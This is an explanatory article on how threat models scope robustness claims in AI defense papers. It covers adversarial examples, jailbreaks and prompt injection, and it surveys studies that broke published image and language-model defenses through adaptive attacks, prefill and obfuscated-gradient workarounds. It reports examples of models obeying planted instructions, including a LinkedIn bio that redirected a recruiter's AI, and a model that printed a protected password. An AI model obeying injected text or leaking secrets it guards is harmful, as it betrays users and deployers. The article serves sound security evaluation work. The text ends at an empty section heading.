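# Threat Models in AI Defense Papers and How Their Claims Are Misread as Guarantees

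## What a defense paper is and what a threat model states

In machine learning, a defense is a method meant to keep a model working correctly when someone tries to make it misbehave. A defense paper usually sets out the method, describes the attacker it should stop and reports how the model performed in tests. The main claim is usually short. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini gives the typical form of a strong claim in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024): the defended model is 95% accurate on handwritten digits when no pixel changes by more than 0.3.

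Each part of that sentence sets a limit. The handwritten digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of the numerals 0 to 9, so the model chooses among ten answers and the claim covers only this kind of image. The 95% is an average over test images under attack, so even if the claim is true, the model gets one attacked image in twenty wrong. The 0.3 is the most an attacker may change the brightness of any pixel, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. The attacker may lighten a black pixel to 0.3 or darken a white one to 0.7, and may change every pixel at once, each in its own direction, but may not change even one pixel by 0.4. Researchers call this limit the perturbation budget and write it ε. They call this version a max-norm bound because it caps the largest change to any single pixel, not the total change.

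Carlini shows what the budget permits with an image of a 7. A person still sees a 7 when the whole image is brightened or darkened by 0.3, or when it is speckled with a mixture of the two. Carlini chose the speckles so that a simple classifier would label the digit as a 0.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such faint changes can fool a classifier. A simple linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes each of *n* pixels by ε, always in the direction that pushes the sum the same way, the sum shifts by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so many small changes can add up to a large shift. With ε at 0.25, this kind of attack made an undefended neural network misread 89.4% of the digits. With ε at 0.5, the attacker can turn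 every image into the same flat grey, so no defense can do better than guessing.

### Three kinds of attack

The doctored 7 is an adversarial example, an input altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after a change too faint to see. The change can also be visible, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out, but it must make the model wrong without changing the right answer. A defense is meant to keep the model giving that answer.

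Language models also face jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse. In a mild case in January 2024, a customer of the British parcel firm DPD could not get its chatbot to help find a missing parcel. He asked it to write a poem criticising the company and then to swear, and it did both (University of Sydney, 2026). DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched the AI off (Reuters, 2024). Defenses against jailbreaks try to make the model refuse, through further training or filters that check the request or the reply.

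Prompt injection works through material that the model reads on a user's behalf. For example, a software developer tired of automated messages from recruiters added an instruction to a LinkedIn profile telling any AI that scanned it to write in Old English and address the developer as "My Lord". Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio* reproduces a recruiter's message that did both. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), the weakness exists because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so text supplied as data can act as a command.

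Defending against prompt injection is harder, because refusing is not enough. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a defense and considers agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as email. An agent that stops at a suspicious line thwarts the attacker but also fails to complete the user's innocent request. The recruiter's model should have ignored the command in the profile and still read the rest of it.

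### The parts of a threat model

No defense stops every conceivable attacker. Someone who can rewrite a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can make it do almost anything. Researchers therefore state a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, partly because a scientific claim must be one that some possible experiment could contradict. Without a threat model, the claim that a model is "robust" is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, depending on which attacker the reader has in mind.

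The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. For the digit claim, any wrong answer counts. An attacker who needs a 7 to be read as a 1 has a harder task, which makes the defender's task easier. In malware detection, the only error that matters may be classifying a malicious program as harmless, since the reverse is mostly a nuisance. With language models, someone also has to decide whether a reply was harmful. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) uses an automatic judge for this and counts partly harmful replies as successes for the attacker. A stricter definition would have given fewer successes for the same replies.

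Knowledge means what the attacker has learned about the model and its protection, such as the architecture, the training data or the presence of a filter. Access means what the attacker can see and alter. Resources are attempts, computing power, time and skill, and they can decide whether an attack succeeds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG, a widely used automated attack on language models, runs for 500 steps with 512 queries at each, or 256,000 queries, to tune a suffix of 20 tokens (fragments of words). A website that cuts users off after a hundred messages would stop this attack, but an attacker running the same model on their own computer would not face that limit.

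The paper by He and colleagues states its threat model in full. The attacker wants the agent to carry out a task of the attacker's choosing while it works for an innocent user. The attacker can plant text in the emails, web pages and documents that the agent retrieves, but cannot change the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, the agent's past actions or its weights. The attacker knows the architecture and the defense, and may query the agent repeatedly and watch what it does. The tests leave out attacks that need gradients, which an attacker with the weights can calculate to find how each change to the input would affect the output.

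Other papers state the exclusions in a sentence. *SoK* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, rules out attackers who can see the training data, retrain the model on their own examples, or write the opening words of its answer. The stated purpose is to study failures that come from the model's own behaviour. The restriction is reasonable for an experiment, but anyone who downloads a model with public weights can retrain it and write the opening words of its answers.

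### Levels of access

Nasr and colleagues separate three levels of access.

| Access | What the attacker sees | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the weights (white-box) | The model's architecture, parameters and internal states | Calculating which change to the input will move the output most |
| Output scores (black-box with logits) | The score the model assigns to each possible label or next token | Estimating that change by trying small variations |
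| Text only (black-box, generation only) | The finished reply, or a bare label | Trial and error, guided only by the replies |

Lower levels of access slow an attacker down but don't make attacks impossible. NIST reports that recent attacks on image classifiers that use only scores or labels typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build the attack on a substitute model whose weights are available and then use it on the target, because the same input often fools both. In principle, a model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one, but the reverse is not true.

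Two papers can both report white-box tests but assume different attackers. NIST's white-box attacker knows the training data as well as the model, while the one in *SoK* does not know the training data. NIST also uses "gray-box" for attackers between white-box and black-box, such as one who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the adaptive attack

An attacker limited to text may still know exactly how the defense works, and computer security has an old rule for this part of a threat model. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captured the whole system, as long as the key stayed secret. A compromised key is easier to replace than a compromised design that is already in use everywhere.

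Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. A defense's method must be treated as public, but the defense may keep a small secret if its owner can easily generate a new one and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random noise generated anew for each input meets both conditions. A fixed random pattern added to all the model's outputs fails the second, because an attacker can recover the pattern by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

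If the attacker knows the method, a defense should be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defense. The tester has to ask why existing attacks fail and how to get around the obstacle. For example, Prompt Sandwiching defends against prompt injection by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, to keep the model focused on it. An attacker who knows this can present the malicious instruction as a step the model must complete before it can fulfil the request, and repeating the request then does little good. Nasr and colleagues attacked this defense with an automated search, whose results included this tactic, and succeeded more than 95% of the time.

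A static test reuses a fixed collection of attacks made without regard to the defense. On the static attacks of a standard benchmark, Nasr and colleagues saw attack success rates as low as 1% against Prompt Sandwiching and a similar method. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, and they can expose a defense that does not work at all. But a good score is weak evidence that a defense works, because the collection holds attacks that worked on earlier models, and a real attacker who finds that they fail will try something else. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient.

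The word "adaptive" has a second meaning, which causes some confusion. He and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers use it for attackers who know the defense, while security researchers use it for attackers who refine their attempts by interacting with the target. If a program rewrites its text after every failure but nobody has studied how the defense works, the attack is adaptive only in the security researchers' sense. A test that follows Kerckhoffs's principle needs an attacker who has studied the defense.

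### How the tests are scored

For classifiers the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Written out for the digit claim, it is the share of images *x* with true label *y* for which

*f*(*x*′) = *y* for every *x*′ with max |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ 0.3,

where *f* is the model and *i* runs over the pixels. Nobody can try every such *x*′, so testers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that survive. The result is an upper bound, since a better attack can only lower it. (A certified claim replaces the search with a proof.) Goodfellow and colleagues, for instance, trained a network on adversarial examples and cut its error rate under their attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, which puts robust accuracy at about 82%. But that attack takes a single step, and Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on it alone. The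 82% describes the network against that one attack and may say little about its resistance to a stronger one.

For language models, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed in a given test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most studies count a harmful request as a success if any of the attacker's tries gets an answer, so the rate depends heavily on the number of tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A success rate of 1% per try becomes 98% over 392 tries. Huang and colleagues reported 89% for their own jailbreak and 31% for GCG against the same model, but their method drew 392 replies to each request, while GCG was scored on one.

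The measured attack success rate also depends on the judge that decides whether each attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge tends to err in different directions on the two systems, the measured rates are 60% and 46%, and one system wrongly looks safer. An attack success rate therefore means little without the threat model, the number of tries and the rule for counting a success.

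### Two different errors

A robustness claim can mislead in two ways. The first is in-scope failure, where the claim is false because an attacker allowed by the threat model can succeed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), for example, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner completely broke six of nine recent defenses, and partially broke a seventh, while staying within each paper's stated limits.

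The other error is out-of-scope reading, which means taking a claim to cover attackers or conditions that its threat model leaves out. The claim itself may be true, and Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside the stated limits, however useful to know about, "is not a break of the defense". A reader makes this error by assuming that the digit claim covers a 7 tilted by twenty degrees. Tilting turns some black pixels white, which changes them by far more than 0.3.

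## What a robustness claim says, and what would refute it

The digit claim covers every permitted change to an image, but its usual short form, "95% robust accuracy", leaves out the word "every". Written in full, a robustness claim has this form:

for every attacker *a* in the set *A* with budget *B*: *M*(*f*, *a*) ≥ *v*

*f* is the defended model, *B* is what the attacker may change or use, *M* measures how well the model performs under attack, and *v* is the level below which *M* should not fall. If *M* is an attack success rate, lower values are better and the claim becomes *M* ≤ *v*. In the digit claim, *A* contains anyone who can alter the pixels, *B* is 0.3 per pixel, *M* is robust accuracy and *v* is 95%. Athalye and colleagues' example of a complete claim is 90% accuracy under a max-norm bound of 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. Even that example needs to specify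 which images the 90% refers to.

A robustness claim carries over to smaller budgets but not necessarily to larger ones. Every change of at most 0.2 per pixel is also a change of at most 0.3, so a model that keeps 95% accuracy at 0.3 keeps at least that much at 0.2, but its accuracy may be lower at 0.4. Similarly, a claim about a set of attackers applies to any subset of them, but not necessarily to attackers outside the set.

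Robust accuracy should count an image as correct only if the model withstands every allowed attack on it. Suppose testers run two attacks, and each fools the model on a different half of the images. Scored separately, each attack leaves the model with 50% accuracy. But an attacker who can try both fools it on every image, so its robust accuracy is zero. Athalye and colleagues therefore ask testers to score each image against whichever attack works best on it, and only then to average across images.

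### Changing the budget, the attacker or the measure

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, shows how much each term matters. It has 21 scenarios in which a language model has a job to do and a rule to keep. In one, a coding assistant can see a previous user's password and must not reveal it. A second language model attacks for up to 15 rounds and reads each reply before trying again, while the defender has no memory of earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models five times per scenario, for a total of 945 battles.

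The budget here is the number of rounds. In the first round, the attackers beat Gemini in 1.0% of battles and never beat Opus or GPT-5.4. Within 15 rounds, they had beaten Opus in 7.9% of battles, GPT-5.4 in 9.5% and Gemini in 16.8%. A tester who stopped after one round could truthfully report almost perfect defenses. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so the higher figures also hold only for a budget of 15 rounds.

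Extra attempts alone do not explain the rise. On three scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave all attackers the same 15 attempts but let only some of them see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies. Those attackers won 13 of 36 battles, and the others won none of 36. Attackers also won less often when the defender could remember the earlier rounds (17 of 54 battles) than when it could not (31 of 54). The main results therefore describe an attacker who opens a new session for each attempt, and do not show that a model gets weaker during one long conversation.

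The choice of scoring rule can change which model looks safer. The benchmark's main rule checks particular parts of a reply, such as the decision field, while a broader rule searches everything the defender wrote for forbidden text. In the same 945 battles, attackers succeeded 108 times under the main rule and 152 times under the broader one. Under the main rule, they beat Opus 25 times and GPT-5.4 30 times, out of 315 battles each, a gap small enough to be chance. Under the broader rule, they beat Opus 48 times and GPT-5.4 34 times. Neither rule is clearly right, since some of the extra successes are replies that only repeated a string the attacker had supplied. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published conclusions about relative safety rest on comparing rates that measure different things.

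Carlini and colleagues describe two common measures of robustness for image classifiers. One is how badly the model does when the attacker is held to a fixed budget, and the other is the average size of the change needed to fool the model. These measures can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose model A fails on half its images at a change of 0.2 and on the rest at 0.48, while model B fails on all of them at 0.31. Fooling A takes a larger change on average, 0.34 against 0.31, but at a budget of 0.3, A fails on half its images and B fails on none.

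### Four statements that sound alike

People use the word "robust" for four statements that need different evidence.

| Statement | Evidence it needs | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| "These attacks failed." | A record of the attacks, with code and settings | A rerun in which the same attacks succeed |
| "No attacker in *A* succeeds more than *x*% of the time." | A thorough search for the best attack in *A*, which can always miss something | One attack from *A* that succeeds more often than that |
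| "This is proved for all of *A*." | A correct proof, and a system that meets its assumptions | One counterexample inside the set, or an error in the proof |
| "The system is secure." | No amount of observation is enough | One harmful outcome, whoever causes it |

"These attacks failed" describes a past result, and it stays true even if another method later defeats the defense. The claim about every attacker in *A* is a prediction, so a new method can refute it. A single misread image usually isn't enough to do so. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) points out that a reported robust accuracy already allows for some failures. To refute the digit claim, a critic has to push accuracy below 95%.

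By contrast, a single counterexample inside the certified range refutes a certified claim about a particular image. Jung and Szyller looked for counterexamples to two certified defenses and found none. The proofs behind such claims still depend on their premises, and Carlini and colleagues note that they generally cover only a specific set of examples.

A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can confirm that it is secure, no matter how long it goes without being attacked. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains that a system with no known weakness may be secure, or it may have a weakness that nobody has found yet.

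By contrast, a warning that a system is insecure is hard to refute if it sets no date. Herley used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but that doesn't refute the claim that somebody will eventually guess it. Similarly, if a company tells customers they are unsafe without its filter, and those without it come to no harm, the company can always answer that the attack is still to come.

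### Why failed attacks give only an upper bound

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound because testers can try only some of the attacks in *A*:

lowest accuracy over the attacks tried ≥ lowest accuracy over all attacks in *A*

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a proof gives a lower bound. Suppose testers attack a classifier on 100 images and fool it on 20, while a proof shows that no attack within the threat model can fool it on 50 of the others. The true robust accuracy on these images is between 50% and 80%. The remaining 30 images are unresolved because the testers found no adversarial examples for them, but the proof doesn't rule them out.

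Random testing does little to close this gap. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker deliberately searches for the failing case and may find it quickly. A failed attack's value as evidence of robustness therefore depends on how good the search was.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a test for the attack used to evaluate a defense. Testers modify the defense so that adversarial examples are certain to exist, then run the same attack on it. If the attack misses them, its failure against the real defense is poor evidence of robustness. An attack that finds them has passed a minimum test, though a better attack may still exist.

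### One defense under several threat models

A case from 2026 shows how much the verdict on a single defense can change. It concerns distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Companies that sell access to a model worry that competitors will copy its abilities this way. Several research groups have proposed altering the teacher's outputs so that they remain useful to customers but a student trained on them learns poorly.

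Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, examine one such method, antidistillation sampling. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a next token according to a list of probabilities. The defense shifts those probabilities:

new probability of a token ∝ exp( (log *p*) / τ + λΔ )

Here *p* is the token's usual probability and τ is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. Δ estimates how much learning that token would harm a student model, and the defender calculates it on a stand-in student. λ sets the strength of the defense, and at zero the teacher model generates text normally. As λ rises, the text becomes worse training material, but the teacher also makes more mistakes.

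Libon and colleagues describe the attacker as (*Q*, *D*, *P*). The query budget *Q* is the total number of requests the attacker can send to the teacher. The data budget *D* is the number of different questions the attacker has available. The interface profile *P* describes what users can send, what the provider does to the answer, and what users get back, such as the teacher's full reasoning or only a summary.

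A robustness claim should not assume any limit on what attackers do on their own computers, because the provider has no control over it. Athalye and colleagues had similarly argued that an image classifier does not become more robust when an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. A query limit is different, since a provider can try to enforce it.

Libon and colleagues kept the models and data of the original evaluation. The attacker had 5,231 school mathematics problems, and the team focused on settings where the teacher still solved at least 70% of them. In the original test, the attacker asked each question once and trained the student on the raw answers, so *Q* equalled *D*. The defense looked good under those conditions, lowering the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%. At the defense's stronger settings, the student did worse than if it had never seen the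 teacher's answers.

The first improvement to the attack stayed within that threat model, using no extra queries and no knowledge of the defense. The defended teacher often fell into repetition. In one example it correctly calculated that a man spends 72 minutes a day on his dog, then wrote "xD" for line after line. Libon and colleagues wrote a simple program to delete repetitions before training, and the student then did better than an untrained one at every setting in the range. The original figures had therefore overstated the protection even against an attacker within the threat model.

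Next they raised the query budget, since an attacker who gets a wrong answer can ask again, as an honest customer would. With twice as many queries as questions, the student learned almost as much at the defense's three weakest settings as it would have from a teacher using ordinary sampling. For the stronger settings, they gave the attacker as many queries as an honest user would need on average to get a correct answer, and the student again learned almost as much. A defense that spoils more answers gives everyone a reason to ask more often, so limiting the attacker to one query per question is hard to justify.

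The last change was to the interface. Some services offer prefill, which lets a user write the opening of the model's reply. Libon and colleagues used it to make every reply begin with the word "First". This made the teacher's next-token predictions more certain, so the defense changed its choice of token less often. The student gained about five percentage points, and with larger query budgets it recovered almost completely at every setting in the range. A provider that used this defense and offered prefill would have very little protection left. DeepSeek offers prefill, while Anthropic dropped it from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards, so the same defense could deserve different verdicts at the two companies.

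Libon and colleagues write that the defense "can be neutralized by a one-token prefix", which slightly overstates their results. Prefill added its five points after deleting repetitions and making extra queries had already produced much of the gain. The experiment also covers only one defense, one set of problems and fairly small models. It does establish that "this defense prevents distillation" is neither true nor false until someone specifies *Q*, *D* and *P*. The team recommends setting the budgets to match a real attacker's resources, matching the interface to the service that will use the defense, and retesting whenever that service changes.

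### What an average hides

Even a fully specified robustness claim may give little information about the inputs an attacker would choose. Suppose a digit classifier has 95% robust accuracy, meaning that it gets 5% of attacked images wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, it misreads about 5% of the images of each digit. But if they all fall on sevens, which make up about a tenth of the images, it misreads about half the sevens.

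Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern. The 7.9% success rate against Opus was an average over 21 scenarios. In the scenario involving the previous user's password, attackers won 9 of 15 battles, and 30 of 60 in a larger repeat. In one battle, Opus refused to reveal the password, then printed it while explaining how to encode it. Gemini rarely leaked the password, but it was weak in a scenario where attackers used a forged message to push it to accept a research paper. In the repeat of that scenario, attackers won 26 of 60 battles against Gemini and none of 60 against Opus. A company choosing a coding assistant would learn more from the password scenario than from either model's average.

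Jung and Szyller planted weak spots in models trained to resist adversarial examples, then looked for them. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Before training, they picked 1% of the training images, choosing ones where a small change seemed likely to alter the model's answer. They labelled each of these images, which they call canaries, with the wrong class that another model had ranked as the most likely mistake. After training, they checked which canaries the model had learned to misclassify, then searched for a small change that would bring back the correct label.

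One of the models used Madry adversarial training, a standard method. It classified 81.16% of ordinary test images correctly without an attack. An ordinary attack with a budget of 8/255 per pixel succeeded on 36.82% of those correctly classified images, leaving a robust accuracy of about 51%. At the same budget, the search restored the correct label on 91.10% of the canaries the model had learned.

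The 91.10% does not mean that an attacker can fool this model on nine images in ten. The canaries were training images chosen because they were easy to push from one class to another, and all of them had false labels. The change moved the model from a false label it had learned back to the true one, which may well be easier than the reverse. The figure also excludes the 32.60% of canaries whose false label the model never learned. The attacker in the threat model cannot alter the training data, so only a tester can plant canaries. Jung and Szyller say that their audit "makes no statement about an average sample".

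The audit is more useful for comparing defenses that have similar average robustness. Three training methods gave robust accuracies between about 50% and 53%, but the share of canaries restored ranged from 64.29% to 91.10%. Part of that spread may come from how many false labels each model learned, since the model with the lowest restoration rate had learned 98% of them.

### Why scope is harder to state for language models

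The budget for images keeps the right answer fixed, so any other answer is an error. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models have no comparable boundary. A chatbot should not explain how to build a bomb, however the request is worded. Because that output is forbidden whether or not the prompt is close to some original input, researchers usually let the attacker write anything. *A* is therefore enormous, and no natural *B* limits it.

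The measure is also harder to define. Anyone can check whether a model misread a digit, but people disagree about whether a reply is harmful, and non-experts may not know whether a set of instructions would work. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a defense uses the test's own automatic judge as a filter and blocks every reply the judge flags as harmful. The defense would get a perfect score by definition, even if the judge missed half the harmful replies. Some successful attacks are also trivial, such as when a user gets a model to repeat a harmful text and learns nothing new from it.

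The model itself, *f*, may also change. Companies update their models and filters without announcing it, so a claim tested in March may be about a system that no longer exists in June.

Rando and colleagues set out several of the arguments on the other side. The pixel budget was always a simplification, and researchers who let attackers write anything are finally studying the problem that companies face. These researchers could set similar limits for text, such as a maximum number of added words, but have mostly chosen not to. Stopping jailbreaks may also be simpler in principle, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, whereas an image classifier must still identify a cat when there is one. Rando and colleagues reply that users can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions, which makes the outputs to avoid hard to define.

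Despite this difficulty, a robustness claim should state its scope. Libon and colleagues limited queries and interface features without restricting what the attacker could write. Jain and colleagues limited the number of rounds and made most successes checkable by computer, for example by looking for an approval in a particular field. Such checks suit prompt injection better than jailbreaking, because a program can check whether an email went to the attacker. For jailbreaks, an honest claim has to name the judge and the list of forbidden requests, because its meaning depends on both.

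### When an out-of-scope attack counts as a break

Carlini and colleagues say that an attack outside a defense's stated limits does not count as a break. In their example, a defense covers changes with a Euclidean size of at most 1.5, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel, and an attack fools the model by changing every pixel by less than 0.1. Although 0.1 is less than 1.5, such an attack on a 784-pixel MNIST image can have a Euclidean size of nearly 2.8. If its size exceeds 1.5, the attack does not refute the claim.

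Authors could abuse this rule by excluding every attacker who might succeed. If a paper states that its attacker does not know the defense exists, an attacker who does know and gets through has not contradicted the paper. But such an exclusion goes against Kerckhoffs's principle, and Athalye and colleagues hold that a convincing threat model must at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method and send queries. The claim may be true, but the threat model is at fault because it leaves out anyone who has read the paper.

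An unstated limit is harder to judge than a bad exclusion. The original test of antidistillation sampling sent each question once, and Libon and colleagues describe that limit as implicit. A condition of the experiment does not automatically become a condition of the claim. If a paper claims that its defense stops distillation and gives no query limit, a student trained with two queries per question is a fair counterexample. That student would be out of scope if the paper had claimed only that the defense works against one query per question. Authors who want to rely on a limit have to state it before the attack appears, because otherwise they could declare every successful attack out of scope.

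An attack can also refute one sentence in a paper but not another. If a theorem covers only a defined set of attackers, a successful attack from outside that set doesn't refute the theorem, but it does refute a title that promises "secure" language models.

Cryptographers met this problem in the 1990s, when NIST held a contest to choose a new encryption standard. One candidate was a cipher called DFC, which its designers said had provable security. According to NIST's *Status Report on the First Round*, they had proved that one component protected the cipher against some forms of attack, under a certain mathematical model. Other researchers then attacked reduced versions of DFC with methods outside that model. The designers conceded that provable security "is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability", but maintained that it still added something. The attacks did not refute the proof,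 but NIST was choosing a cipher for general use, where attackers would not keep to the model, and it treated the attacks as a reason to question the proof's value.

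## Defenses that failed inside their own threat model

The attacks on DFC did not invalidate its proof. Defenses for AI models have often failed in a worse way, against attackers who kept to the stated limits. Individual cases can't show how often this happens, because researchers usually publish only the attacks that work. A few teams have attacked whole batches of published defenses. Their results come closer to a failure rate, though much depends on how they chose the defenses and whether they stayed within each paper's threat model.

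### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten methods for detecting doctored images and bypassed all ten. A detector adds less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can look for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner tried attackers with no knowledge, partial knowledge and full knowledge of the detector, so some of their successful attacks may have fallen outside the threat model in that detector's paper.

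The 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues gives a cleaner count because they tested all nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand a white-box attacker without offering a proof. They left out two defenses with proofs and one that claimed only black-box protection. They used each paper's own images and perturbation budget. Six defenses failed completely, one failed partly and two held.

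The PixelDefend paper claimed 46% accuracy under attack for its defense, which tries to clean an image before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 9%. They reduced another defense's accuracy from over 60% to zero at the smallest budget its paper had considered. Defense-GAN, the one partial failure, still classified 55% of the attacked digits correctly. One of the six methods that failed completely was not intended as a defense, according to its authors, but their paper had argued that it was hard to evade and had reported a failed adaptive attack as evidence.

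By 2020, authors were expected to attack their own defenses adaptively. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences. The original papers had generally tried adaptive attacks, but these were too weak or aimed at the wrong part of the defense. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen for what they could teach, so the result is not an estimate of how often defenses fail.

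### How a defense can blind the test

Seven of the nine ICLR defenses shared an underlying fault that Athalye and colleagues named obfuscated gradients. In the usual white-box attack, the attacker calculates the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel on the model's output. The attacker then moves every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attack, recalculates the gradient, and repeats this many times within the budget. Testers use the same procedure to measure robust accuracy.

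Thermometer encoding is a defense that replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, brightnesses of 0.68 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. Because a tiny change in the pixel leaves the row unchanged, the gradient is zero, and an attack that searches by gradient has no direction to follow. The attack stalls, and the tester records the image as correctly classified.

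The image may still be vulnerable. If the budget is 0.031, the attacker can raise that pixel from 0.68 to 0.711, which crosses the next level and adds another 1 to the row. This changes the model's input, and enough such changes can make it misread the image. The defense has stopped one search method from finding the adversarial examples, but it hasn't removed them.

"Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" proposed a defense that converts pixel values into discrete steps. Ordinary gradients do not work through these steps, so the paper included an attack designed for the encoding. Against that attack, a network that combined the encoding with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) kept 80% accuracy on small colour photographs. Athalye and colleagues built a stronger attack by replacing the steps with a smooth approximation when computing gradients,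 then tested the resulting images on the real defense. Accuracy fell to 30%. A network with adversarial training but no encoding kept about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attributed this to training with the weaker attack, which had prepared the network only for that attack.

Randomness can have a similar effect. One of the nine defenses resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so a gradient calculated for one arrangement was a poor guide to the next. The paper reported 32.8% accuracy under attack and dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many arrangements and reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model in ten out of ten trials. Other defenses ran the image through such a long chain of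 calculations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew too large to use.

A tester can often spot the problem by looking for results that a good search could not produce. A bigger budget should never make an attack less successful, and an attack with no limit on its budget should always succeed. A black-box attack should not do better than a white-box one, since an attacker with the weights can ignore them. The thermometer paper reported results that violate this last rule. Images made to fool a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% reported against a white-box attacker. The white-box attacker could have used the same images, so the paper already contained evidence against its main claim.

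### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr and colleagues ran the largest exercise of this kind for language models. Their paper appeared in October 2025 and was on the programme of USENIX Security 2026. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose twelve well-known defenses that covered a wide range of techniques. They followed each paper's own evaluation method and added some benchmarks. For each defense they used the attack they thought most likely to work, and they checked by hand that the successful attacks had not merely fooled an automatic judge.

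| Type of defense | Name | Success under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% and 98%, with two kinds of attack |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
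| A hidden check | Data Sentinel | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defense |

Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, for example, reported 2% on the static attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. That figure may be accurate for those attacks, but a company that applied it to attackers in general would have underestimated the attack success rate by 94 percentage points.

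MELON runs the model a second time with a different, hidden request and looks for actions that appear in both runs, which suggests that planted text caused them. The method depends on the attacker not knowing the hidden request. MELON is an especially clear case because it failed even though the attacker was not given that request. An automated search that knew nothing about the defense still succeeded 76% of the time, so keeping the method secret would have helped little. Full knowledge of the published method raised the success rate to 95%.

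The results for the filters are more open to dispute because the automated attack had access to each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, and a company could keep that score private. An attack with less information would be harder, but the outcome of a public contest suggests it would still be possible.

More than 500 people took part in that contest, and together they defeated every defense they faced, often with little information about the system. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. They also succeeded 123 times against the filters, even in the strictest setting. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants succeeded in 100% of cases, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

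The 100% figure counts a scenario as lost if anyone in the contest beat it. It reflects the combined efforts of hundreds of people, so it is a poor guide to the chance that one person will succeed. The collective figure may be more relevant for a public chatbot with millions of users, but it overstates the danger to an internal tool that few outsiders can reach.

Nasr and colleagues see some value in the twelve defenses. They consider filters easy to install and worth having against unsophisticated attackers, and PIGuard resisted attacks better than the others. They are harsher about the defenses that only add instructions to the prompt. The same kinds of attack worked on models with these defenses as on unprotected models.

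### Does unlimited computing power make the test unfair?

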